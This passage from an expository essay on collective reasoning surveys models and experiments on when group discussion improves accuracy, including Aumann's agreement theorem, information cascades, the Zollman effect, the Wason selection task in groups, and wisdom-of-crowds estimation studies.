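The last of these appears as a separate type only in Dietrich and Spiekermann's 2022 draft. The published version lists the other four.

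Discussion does harm in all five cases because it makes the overcounting worse. A few pieces of evidence reach everybody and influence every vote, while each of the rest influences only the vote of the person who holds it. Suppose three voters privately hold evidence of +1, +1 and −1.5, where positive numbers favour the right answer. Without discussion, they vote correctly by two to one. If only the third speaks and the other two add her evidence to their own, their totals fall to −0.5 and the group is unanimously wrong, although the combined evidence still favours the right answer.

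The same thing can happen in larger groups. If nine people each have one private source with σ = 2, each is right 69 percent of the time, and without discussion their majority is right 89 percent of the time. If all nine shared and absorbed everything, they would be right 93 percent of the time. But if only one person speaks and the other eight absorb her evidence, the majority is right only about 80 percent of the time, which is worse than with no discussion.

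Condorcet's theorem implicitly assumes that each voter's evidence is wholly private, and Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that this assumption has biased the debate against discussion. Real voters' evidence usually overlaps, so a vote without discussion already overcounts some of it. But discussion doesn't always correct this, because people are more likely to mention a fact when more of them know it. Psychologists study the same tendency with hidden profiles.

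Discussion is more dependable against the other two failures. In the simulations, it rarely made the voters' evidence more unequal, and when it did, the majority became less accurate only if the overcounting also got worse. For evidence that matters only in combination, a proof shows that if nobody forgets anything during the discussion, people who had only part of a combination may learn the rest, and those who had all of it keep it.

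Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend that everyone contribute substantially, though not necessarily equally, and that no piece of evidence be privileged. They present the benefit of such discussion as a conjecture supported by simulations. This description is fair because the simulated people never lie and are never swayed by a confident tone. *Deliberation and Epistemic Democracy* (Pivato and Ding, 2019) presents a related model in which people disclose evidence to win others over to their current view. Whether discussion helps then depends on the voting rule, the size of the group and the presence of neutral members whom the others try to persuade. This last condition is close to Mill's view that the disinterested bystander gains most from a dispute.

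### Agreeing to disagree

People often tell each other only their conclusions, without the evidence. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that even conclusions can be enough to eliminate disagreement between rational people. His theorem concerns two people who are each estimating the probability of some event. It has these premises:

- They have the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any private information.
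- They revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule when they learn something.
- Each knows what kinds of information the other might have received, though not which information the other did receive.
- Their current probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows hers, knows that the other knows that she knows, and so on without end.

Under these premises the two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have quite different information.

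The proof is short. Let A be the event in question and C the narrowest fact that is common knowledge between them. C covers several possible pieces of information that the first person might have received, I₁ to Iₖ, which exclude one another. If her probability q₁ is common knowledge, it must be the same whichever of these she received. So for each of them:

P(A and Iⱼ) = q₁ × P(Iⱼ)

Adding these equations gives P(A and C) = q₁ × P(C). The same reasoning about the second person gives P(A and C) = q₂ × P(C), so q₁ = q₂.

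It isn't enough for each person to know the other's probability. Aumann shows this with an abstract example, which can be retold as a burglary. There are four equally likely suspects. Ann and Bob live upstairs, and Carl and Dora live downstairs. Detective Holt has found out which floor the thief lives on, and Detective Reyes has found out whether Dora did it. Each knows what the other was investigating, but not the result. The thief is in fact Ann, and the question for the detectives is whether the thief is a woman.

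Holt knows that the thief was Ann or Bob, so his probability is 1/2. Reyes has ruled out only Dora, so hers is 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, because Holt knows that Reyes must have cleared Dora, and Reyes knows that Holt would say 1/2 whichever floor the thief lived on. They still disagree, because Reyes can't be sure that Holt knows her number. If the thief lived downstairs, Holt would not know whether she had cleared Dora.

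Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, turned the theorem into a process of talk. Two people with the same prior and a finite range of possible information take turns to state their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. They proved that this always ends in agreement after finitely many steps. The detectives' conversation would go as follows:

1. Holt says 1/2, which tells Reyes nothing new.
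2. Reyes says 1/3, which tells Holt that she has cleared Dora. He knew that already.
3. Holt says 1/2 again. If the thief lived downstairs, he would now know that it was Carl and would say 0. Reyes concludes that the thief lives upstairs.
4. Reyes says 1/2.

Holt never changes his mind, and that persuades Reyes. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that two people can repeat the same conflicting opinions for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Their later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), proves that almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation. The only exception is a conversation in which one person claims complete certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. So a transcript of two people repeatedly contradicting each other doesn't prove that either of them is irrational.

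People can also agree without learning anything from each other. Suppose two people each see a different one of two tossed coins, and each states the probability that the coins match. Each says 1/2, whatever she has seen, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although they could settle the question by telling each other what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that, in their model, stating probabilities almost always leads to the same result as pooling the evidence. But two people can infer each other's evidence from these probabilities only if they state them exactly and know which evidence would have produced them, so someone who says "probably" reveals much less.

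### Why real disagreement persists

Many people know each other's opinions, respect each other and still disagree. If the theorem is correct, at least one of its premises must be false in their case.

An obvious possible explanation for persistent disagreement is that people don't share a common prior. But the economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who have always had the same information have no basis for different probabilities. Aumann acknowledges that persistent disagreement might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, but he doesn't find it conclusive, because people may also suspect each other of systematic biases like those described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. He reports Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think. A person who suspects her opponent of this has a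 reason not to move all the way towards his view, and he may suspect the same of her.

People also often don't know how much evidence an opinion is based on. Aumann imagines two people estimating the chance that a coin will next land heads, who initially consider every possible bias equally likely. One has seen three heads and a tail, and the other has seen one head and three tails, so their estimates are 2/3 and 1/3. But a person who had seen a single head would also say 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, each may reasonably give more weight to her own estimate. The theorem implies that they would eventually agree if they kept exchanging revised probabilities, but they would agree much sooner if they listed their tosses.

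Listing the evidence helps less when people disagree about what it means. If one reader trusts a newspaper and another thinks it prints the opposite of the truth, the same article can make them disagree more. Their priors differ about the newspaper as well as about the events it reports. The theorem also assumes that people believe each other's stated opinions, which is a strong assumption for negotiators or politicians.

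Aumann thought his result might give a theoretical foundation to methods of reconciling expert opinion, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the rest of the panel's. He added that reconciling opinions makes sense as an indirect way of exchanging information, but not if the experts simply start from different priors.

### Information cascades

A person's choice usually reveals less about their evidence than their stated probability does. In a simple example, visitors to a town choose one after another between two restaurants, one of which is better. Each has a private tip that is right two times in three. They can see which restaurant earlier visitors entered, but can't hear their tips. A visitor who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own tip.

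The first two visitors each follow their own tip. If they choose the same restaurant, the third knows that two tips favour it. Even if her own tip favours the other one, it is outnumbered two to one, so she should follow them. Her choice then reveals nothing about her tip, so the fourth visitor and everyone after him are in the same position. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch analysed this pattern, called an information cascade, in 1992. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model of herding the same year.

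If the first two visitors choose differently, their tips cancel out and the third starts afresh. The probabilities for each such pair are:

- both right: 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9
- both wrong: 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9
- one of each: 4/9

A cascade starts as soon as a pair agrees. Such a pair is wrong with probability (1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5, so one cascade in five settles on the worse restaurant. This figure assumes that people follow their own tip when the evidence is balanced. If they toss a coin instead, the second visitor's choice reveals less about their tip, and two cascades in seven settle on the worse restaurant.

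The visitors would do far better if they pooled their tips and took a majority vote. Five of them would be right 79 percent of the time, seven 83 percent, and 101 more than 99.9 percent. In a cascade, even a million visitors are right only 80 percent of the time, the same as the first pair to agree. Each visitor makes the best choice available to her rather than simply conforming, but from the third visitor onwards, her choice may not reveal her own tip, which the others could have used.

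People who share their choices therefore don't necessarily share their evidence. The choices of a hundred diners in a full restaurant may reflect only two tips, even though they look like a hundred separate opinions. If the third visitor said that her tip was for the other place, the fourth would know that the tips were two to one, and his own could still affect his choice. The same problem arises in a committee whose members announce their votes in turn without giving reasons.

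Cascades are also fragile in theory, because everyone knows how little evidence they rest on. A newspaper review that is more reliable than a private tip can overturn a cascade even after a thousand people have joined it. Cascades are therefore a better model of fashions than of convictions, which people often keep despite strong evidence.

The simple model may overstate how accurate the first people to decide are. In *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions*, Stickler, Ott and colleagues (2023) modelled rational observers who never communicate, see partly the same evidence, and decide as soon as they have enough of it. The first to decide was less accurate than an observer working alone, and early deciders could be up to 20 percent less accurate than late ones. Misleading shared evidence can lead one person to decide quickly while others hesitate because their private evidence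 points the other way. If others then copied the first person to decide, they would be following the least reliable member of the group.

### Scientists testing two treatments

In the models described so far, the evidence already exists and the group has to use it well. Scientists also have to produce evidence, and their beliefs affect which experiments they run. The philosopher Kevin Zollman examined this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had developed.

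Suppose doctors have an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that they know works either 50.1 or 49.9 percent of the time. The new one is in fact better, but the doctors don't know this. Each starts with her own probability that it is better. In every round, she gives her patients the treatment she currently favours, sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and updates her probability by Bayes' rule. She learns nothing from using the old treatment, because its success rate is already known. If every doctor comes to favour the old treatment, nobody tests the new one again, so they never discover their mistake.

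In one example, three doctors assign probabilities of 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55 to the new treatment being better, and each tries it on 1,000 patients. On average, 1,503 of the 3,000 patients should recover, but there is about a 15 percent chance that 1,474 or fewer will. If the doctors share all their results, a total of 1,474 is low enough to bring even the most optimistic doctor's probability just below one half, and all three abandon the better treatment. If the recoveries were 480, 480 and 514, and the 514 were the most optimistic doctor's patients, seeing only her own results would have raised her probability to 0.58, and she would have kept using the new treatment.

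A fully connected community is vulnerable because results that are misleading by chance reach everyone at the same time. In Zollman's simulations, communities in which each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours settled on the better treatment more often than fully connected ones, though more slowly. Sparse connections let different opinions survive long enough for someone to continue testing. Philosophers now call this the Zollman effect. Unlike in an information cascade, the scientists share all their evidence honestly, but this evidence leads them to stop collecting more.

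*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, examines how general the effect is. They varied the size of the community, the number of trials in each round and the difference between the treatments. They found the effect only in a small part of the range, where the problem is especially hard because the community is small, each round produces little data and the treatments are almost equally good. Elsewhere, both kinds of community nearly always find the better treatment, and the fully connected one finds it faster.

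The effect depends on the two treatments being hard to tell apart. When the new treatment works 50.1 percent of the time, a trial on 1,000 patients makes it look worse than the old one about 46 percent of the time. If it worked 55 percent of the time, this would happen in fewer than one trial in a thousand, so there would be almost no misleading results to spread. The effect is therefore a weak reason to restrict communication in general, especially since a community rarely knows in advance whether its problem is hard enough.

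There are also remedies that don't restrict communication. In Zollman's model, a single doctor who kept testing the new treatment regardless of what she believed would eventually convince a fully connected community that it was better, because everyone would see her results. A funding body could pay for such trials without hiding anyone's results.

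## Experiments on problems with a provable answer

The simulated people in these models understand every argument they absorb. Psychologists test whether real people can tell a good argument from a bad one by giving groups problems with a provable answer and counting how many solve them. Discussion should help with such problems because their demonstrability is high, although Mill expected it to help least with them.

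### The four-card problem

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known of these problems, the Wason selection task, in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants pick the cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

| Card | What on the back would break the rule? | Turn it over? |
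|---|---|---|
| A | An odd number | Yes |
| K | Nothing, because the rule covers only vowels | No |
| 4 | Nothing, because a consonant may also have an even number | No |
| 7 | A vowel | Yes |

Only about one person in ten chooses just A and 7. Most choose A and 4, which match the vowel and the even number in the rule. Turning over the 4 might reveal a case that fits the rule, but never one that breaks it. Psychologists therefore often attribute the mistake to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for an idea and neglect evidence against it.

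Because so few people solve the problem alone, a majority vote among five would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. Groups that discuss the problem do far better. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to students working alone and to groups of five or six. As Sperber recounts in *Reasoning as a social competence*, 9 percent of the individuals solved it, compared with 70 percent of the groups. Among groups whose members had first tried the problem alone, 80 percent solved it.

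Psychologists call the usual pattern on such problems "truth wins", meaning that once one member understands the answer, she convinces the rest. But if 9 percent of people can solve the problem alone, only 38 percent of groups of five and 43 percent of groups of six will contain such a person. Moshman and Geil's groups showed an assembly bonus, because they solved it much more often than that, and some succeeded even though no member had been right alone.

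Later experiments found smaller but still large gains. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite one in which the success rate was 9 percent for people working alone and 50 percent for groups, and another in which the rates were 20 and 63 percent. The second took place in Japan, so the effect isn't confined to Western students.

People seem to know which problems suit discussion, but not how much it helps. In *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, Richardson and Keil (2022) asked adults and children aged seven to ten how best to get help with various questions. For logic puzzles, all ages preferred a single answer from five people who had talked together over separate answers from fifty people. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*,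 Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the card problem. Most people, including specialists, underestimated how much discussion would help.

### Five hundred online groups

In *DeliData*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2023) gave the card problem to 1,579 people in 500 groups, nearly all recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person answered alone, discussed the problem with their group in a text chat for about five minutes, and then answered alone again. The share of correct answers rose from 11 percent to 33 percent. On a finer score, which gives a quarter of a point for each card treated correctly, 64 percent of the groups improved. In 43.8 percent of the groups where at least one member ended with the right answer, nobody had started with it.

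The gain is smaller than Moshman and Geil's partly because the groups were smaller, with about three members on average. If 11 percent of people are right alone, only 30 percent of groups of three will include such a person. The scoring also differed. Moshman and Geil counted groups that gave a right joint answer, whereas the online participants each submitted their own, so a group in which one of three members answered correctly counted as only a third right.

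Effort probably mattered too. In a pilot with volunteers from a university psychology department, the share of correct answers rose from 19 to 57 percent. The volunteers exchanged 39 messages per group, compared with 28 in the paid groups, and Karadzhov and colleagues suggest that the volunteers were more dedicated.

Correct answers often failed to spread in these short chats. When exactly one member had been right at the start, that person convinced at least one other in only 35 percent of cases. It was rarer for someone with the right answer to give it up, which happened in 4 percent of all groups.

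These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of discussion. The researchers discarded 160 conversations that were too short, were of poor quality or had too few active members, so the results describe groups that actually talked. The study also had no comparison group of people who reconsidered their answers alone.

Karadzhov and colleagues compared transcripts from groups that found the right answer when no member had it at the start with transcripts from groups in which someone had been right from the start. The groups that discovered the answer spent a larger share of their messages on giving reasons and asking questions that prompted further discussion, and a smaller share on proposing solutions. These differences give some idea of how they found it.

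*The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024), a later analysis of the same chats, found that groups gained more when their members started with more varied answers, whether or not one of those answers was right. Groups of three or more also gained more than pairs, but the variety of starting answers accounted for this. Since nobody assigned people to varied or uniform groups, the comparison can't prove that variety caused the larger gains.

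### Reasoning as argument

No member of these groups received any new facts, so why did talking help? Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), propose that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. This is the argumentative theory of reasoning, and it runs as follows:

1. People gain a great deal from what others tell them, but others may mislead them, so listeners have to be wary.
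2. A wary listener will reject some true and useful claims because she has no reason to trust the speaker.
3. A speaker can overcome her distrust by showing that his claim follows from things she already believes.
4. Both sides benefit if speakers are good at finding such arguments and listeners are good at judging them.

The theory predicts that people will produce biased reasons, because a speaker who wants to persuade needs arguments for his own side. It also predicts that people will judge other people's reasons more carefully than their own, because a listener needs to separate good arguments from bad ones. Someone reasoning alone produces arguments for her first impression, and nobody challenges them. In a group that disagrees, each member looks for arguments for one side, and the others check them.

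Mercier and Sperber support this with experiments in which people defending an opinion to a researcher seldom anticipated objections. But when mock jurors had reached a verdict and then heard a different one, nearly all of them could find arguments against the second verdict. People were able to find objections, but they used that ability mostly on other people's views.

The theory also implies that discussion should help less when everyone already agrees, because nobody has a motive to look for flaws. Mercier later wrote that, in general, the more opinions conflict, the more people judge arguments instead of only producing them, and the better the outcome. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion works best when members disagree but share an incentive for the group to be right.

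### Arguments or confidence?

A simpler explanation is that people who have solved a problem sound confident, and the others follow the most confident speaker. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), tested this by removing the speaker. They gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the students had to find the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10.

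After each puzzle, the student read a printed argument from an earlier participant. The researchers had chosen arguments for the right and wrong answers that were similar in length and contained no phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". When students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, they switched in 45 percent of cases. No student with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

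In another experiment, 215 people solved a puzzle online, rated their confidence and then read an argument against their answer. The most confident were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. Trouche and colleagues then had adults and ten-year-olds solve problems alone, then in groups, then alone again on new problems with the same structure. A member with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident. Many of those who had learned the answer from others also solved the new problem, which they could not have done by copying. This is some of the best evidence that discussion can improve members' own reasoning as well as the group's answer.

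In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it. It spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers, since people who doubt an answer have little reason to adopt it without an explanation.

### Criticisms of the theory

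Groups sometimes adopt a confident member's wrong answer, even on mathematical problems. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek in which pairs solved easy problems together. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, but 7 out of 12 also adopted it when it was wrong. In a study by Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson, people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer often kept quiet if they were unsure of it, so the others never heard the argument for it.

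Trouche and colleagues reply that in multiple-choice tests some people are right by luck and so have no argument to offer. They therefore used only problems where a right answer almost always meant the person understood it. They acknowledge that this makes their experiments a limiting case. The results show that people can follow the better argument and ignore confidence, but they don't show that people usually do so.

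People may not even need to argue to learn from each other. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu replaced discussion of the card problem with auctions in which participants competed. People learned as much from the auctions as from ordinary group discussion, and applied some of what they learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute the learning to the pooling of information and the feedback people got from their winnings. Most committees, however, don't get such prompt feedback on their mistakes.

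The evolutionary part of the theory is harder to test, because groups would also outperform individuals if reasoning had evolved to help groups find the truth together. The experiments support the claim that people judge others' arguments better than their own, however that difference arose. Moshman later stressed that groups can also be less rational than their members, depending on their size, their circumstances and whether people respect one another's reasons.

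### Where the gain shrinks

Even when a problem has a provable answer, the proof may not be easy to find or explain. Massolo and colleagues gave 239 Argentinian students eight syllogisms (short arguments with two premises and a conclusion) and asked whether each conclusion followed logically. Students working alone averaged 5.70 correct answers, and groups of three to five averaged 6.07.

The whole gain came from valid arguments, where accuracy rose from 68 to 81 percent. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, groups did worse than individuals, scoring about 50 percent compared with 61 percent. In one such argument, the premises are that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion is that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would also hold if every writer were a famous woman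 who didn't act.

Massolo and colleagues suggest that people who find a conclusion believable look for a situation in which the premises and the conclusion are all true, and wrongly take it as proof that the conclusion follows. Several people searching together are more likely to find such a situation. If so, discussion strengthened a bias that the members shared. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the analysis counts the 120 people who worked in groups as separate results, although there were at most 40 groups. A second study with 115 students again found no gain on invalid arguments, but the groups' disadvantage on those with believable conclusions was too small to distinguish from chance.

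Discussion helped more with a problem about the climate. In *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018) asked 141 people at an Australian university which of four graphs of future emissions would stop carbon dioxide from building up in the air. Emissions have to fall until they equal what plants and oceans absorb, because carbon dioxide builds up as long as emissions are higher than that, just as a bath keeps filling while the tap runs faster than the drain. Many people instead choose a graph in which emissions level off.

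| | Correct alone at first | Correct after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking again alone | 38% | 38% |
| Pairs | 53% | 65% |
| Groups of four | 41% | 75% |

The people who worked alone were told to question their assumptions, but four in five typed nothing in the ten minutes, so second thoughts are unlikely to explain the groups' gain. Pairs improved too little to rule out chance.

When members of groups of four were asked afterwards what they would have chosen themselves, 61 percent gave the right answer. That was up from 41 percent at first but below the 75 percent of groups that were right, so some members had gone along with a group answer they didn't accept.

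"Truth wins" describes these groups fairly well. Of the 20 groups of four, 15 had at least one member who was right at the start, and 13 of those 15 reached the right answer. Two more groups reached it without such a member. Xie and colleagues argue that having a member who was right at the start can't be the whole explanation, because just as many pairs had one and fewer pairs reached the right answer. But the difference, 15 groups against 13 pairs, is too small to show much. Participants also read each other's written explanations before they talked, and reading alone may have produced some of the gain.

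Chess puzzles have a best move that a computer can identify, but players often can't prove it to each other in a few minutes. In *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) had 107 small groups discuss three puzzles each. Every player chose one of five moves before each discussion and again after it. The move that the chess program Stockfish ranked best scored 1, the second best 1/2, the third best 1/3, and so on. The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552. It went up in 157 of the 321 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and fell in 114.

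In 52 discussions, the best move began as a minority's choice and became the group's most common one. In 60, at least one player had found the best move but the group settled on another. The average score still rose because the first set of discussions raised scores by more than the second lowered them. In 19 of the 162 discussions where nobody began with the best move, the group's most common final answer was better than any member's starting answer, so an assembly bonus is possible in chess but was uncommon.

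Gains were largest on tactical puzzles, where a forced sequence of moves wins material or gives checkmate, and smallest on endgames, where they could have been due to chance. Groups may have done well on tactical puzzles because a player can demonstrate a forced win move by move. Groups also gained more when their members' initial answers differed more in quality, but not when members simply chose a wider variety of moves. As in DeliData, no one had a second try without discussion, so Zhu and colleagues can't tell how much of the average gain came from thinking again.

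### Judging the news

Most public questions are less provable than any of these puzzles. In *Thinking together*, Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026) used a task more like these questions. They asked 111 students to rate two real and two false news stories from 1 (most likely false) to 6 (most likely true). The students then reconsidered each story, either by writing down their reasons alone or in a six-minute video call with two others, and rated it again.

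Ratings of false stories improved from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion, on a scale reversed here so that higher scores mean greater accuracy. After solitary writing, they rose from 3.88 to 4.08, which could have been chance. Discussion with more accurate partners also helped more often than discussion with less accurate partners hurt. When a student's partners had initially been more accurate than she was, her rating improved in 30 of 45 cases. When they had been less accurate, her rating got worse in 16 of 44.

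Students who had discussed one false story also did better on the false story they later considered alone. They may have learned something about judging news, or just become more suspicious. Ratings of the real stories got slightly worse. Carbone and colleagues argue instead that even a weak argument can raise doubts about a story, while confirming one takes facts the students didn't have. Four stories are too few to tell which explanation is right.

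### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

Discussion helps some groups much more than others, so some groups might be better at thinking together, whatever the problem. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a tendency psychologists summarise as general intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They studied 699 people who worked in groups of two to five on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources.

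Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of two studies, a single statistical factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores, and it also predicted how well a group played checkers against a computer. The factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of the members or the intelligence of the smartest member. It was higher in groups whose members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women were better at reading these emotions.

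Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from this line of research in 2017 and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. They argued that some groups may have made little effort on any task, which would make scores on different tasks rise and fall together even without a general ability. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from equal turn-taking or from having more women.

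Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the original set. The way members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. The proportion of women also predicted it, again through skill at reading other people. The sample is much larger than the critics', but Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it was not an independent check. The data are also correlational, so groups may share the conversation more equally because they are doing well.

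Even if the factor is real, it only compares groups with other groups, not with the same people working separately. A group could therefore rank near the top and still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

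## Experiments on numerical estimates

A numerical estimate can be slightly or wildly wrong, so researchers can measure how an exchange changes each person's error. But a correct estimate is usually harder to demonstrate than the solution to a puzzle. Someone who knows roughly how many murders Switzerland records in a year can tell the group, but the others have to decide whether to believe her.

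Galton's study of the ox involved no discussion. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth wrote down guesses of what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The median of the nearly 800 guesses Galton examined was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The median was closer than most of the guesses, and Galton didn't need to know whose judgment to trust. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, write that the median beat every individual guess, but among so many people some almost certainly came within nine pounds.

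### Seeing other people's numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see one another's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and estimated six quantities, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, five times each. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for two quantities, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the remaining two. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with one another.

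The students often got the order of magnitude wrong, and a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average far too high. Their first guesses at Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives less weight to huge ones. The geometric mean of these guesses was 132. Guesses are commonly skewed in this way. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, people's first answers to most of 32 questions also had a long tail of very high numbers.

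When the Zurich students saw other people's answers, they became more confident and their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's error hardly changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, so a range centered on the middle answer had to extend about one person further on each side to include it.

These results are less damaging to exchange than they seem. By the diversity prediction identity, if a group's estimates converge while its collective error stays the same, its members must have become more accurate on average. Simon Farrell showed in a reply that this had happened in the Zurich data. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron were surprised by the Zurich result in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), because earlier research had found that people's estimates improved when they received statistics or arguments from the rest of a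 panel. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) also found that estimates improved by similar amounts whether people saw all the others' answers or only the average.

The better-supported warning from the Zurich research is about relying on a group's advice. Twelve advisers who have seen each other's figures may give very similar answers, and a client could mistake their agreement for twelve independent confirmations.

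### Who influences whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of candies in a jar. Most belonged to networks of 40, in which they saw the average of their neighbours' answers and could revise their own twice. In decentralized networks, everyone had four neighbours. In centralized networks, one randomly chosen person was the hub and saw the average of the other 39 people's answers, while they saw only the hub's. A control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

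| Condition | Change in the error of the group's average |
|---|---|
| Decentralized network | 10% lower |
| Centralized, hub's guess pulled towards the truth | 43% lower |
| Centralized, hub's guess pulled away from the truth | 19% higher |
| No information about others | No clear change |

The estimates in decentralized networks converged, as they had in Zurich, but here the group's average improved in 12 of the 13 networks. The average individual error fell by 23 percent, compared with 3 percent in the control group. Across all questions, centralized networks did not reliably improve, because the person randomly placed at the center was about as likely to mislead the others as to help them.

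Convergence alone can't explain why the average improved. If everyone in a decentralized network moves the same fraction of the way towards their neighbours, the average stays where it was. But people whose guesses were accurate moved less. The model behind the experiment gives each person a self-weight α, which is the weight she puts on her own estimate:

new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of neighbours' estimates

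Suppose a jar holds 100 candies and three people guess 100, 130 and 160, averaging 130. Each then sees the average of the other two guesses. If all three have a self-weight of 0.5, they move to 122.5, 130 and 137.5, and the average is still 130. If the person who said 100 has a self-weight of 0.9 instead, she moves only to 104.5 and the average falls to 124. If only the person who said 160 has a self-weight of 0.9, he moves only to 155.5 and the average rises to 136.

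In the experiment, people with larger errors made larger revisions. This was partly because their estimates were further from their neighbours', but the pattern remained after the researchers allowed for that distance. The decentralized networks where this pattern was strongest also improved the most. Madirolas and de Polavieja propose giving more weight to the estimates of people who are more resistant to influence.

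Becker (2018), in a dissertation also called *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. If so, the two experiments don't conflict.

### Averaging several small discussions

The people in these networks exchanged only numbers, but *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people talked. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions alone, then joined groups of five that tried to agree on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of separate guesses.

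This procedure combines discussion within groups and averaging across them. Talking can lead the members of a group to make the same error, but the groups didn't talk to one another, so their errors could still partly cancel out when the researchers averaged their estimates. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to questions where people can easily judge a proposed answer and have no reason to misstate their views.

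### Breaking a problem into parts

Nobody recorded those conversations, so it was unclear how the groups had improved on their members' guesses. For *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) moved the procedure to online chatrooms and kept the transcripts. They distinguish two ways for a group to reach an estimate. Suppose four people think the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. They could drop the extremes and average the other two, which gives 350 metres, only 26 too many. Or they could set their guesses aside and reason that the tower is about as tall as a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high, which also gives 350. The second approach is a Fermi estimate, in which people break a hard question into easier ones, guess the answer to each and combine the results.

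The two methods happen to agree here, but they fail in different circumstances. If all four people had guessed less than 200 metres, any average of their guesses would also have been below 200, while the calculation would still have given 350. But a bad guess at the number of storeys would ruin the calculation, however good the original guesses were.

The first study involved 500 people in Argentina, in groups of four, and had three stages:

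1. Each person answered eight questions alone.
2. Each group discussed four of the questions, chosen at random, for up to five minutes each and tried to agree on an answer.
3. Each person answered all eight questions again alone.

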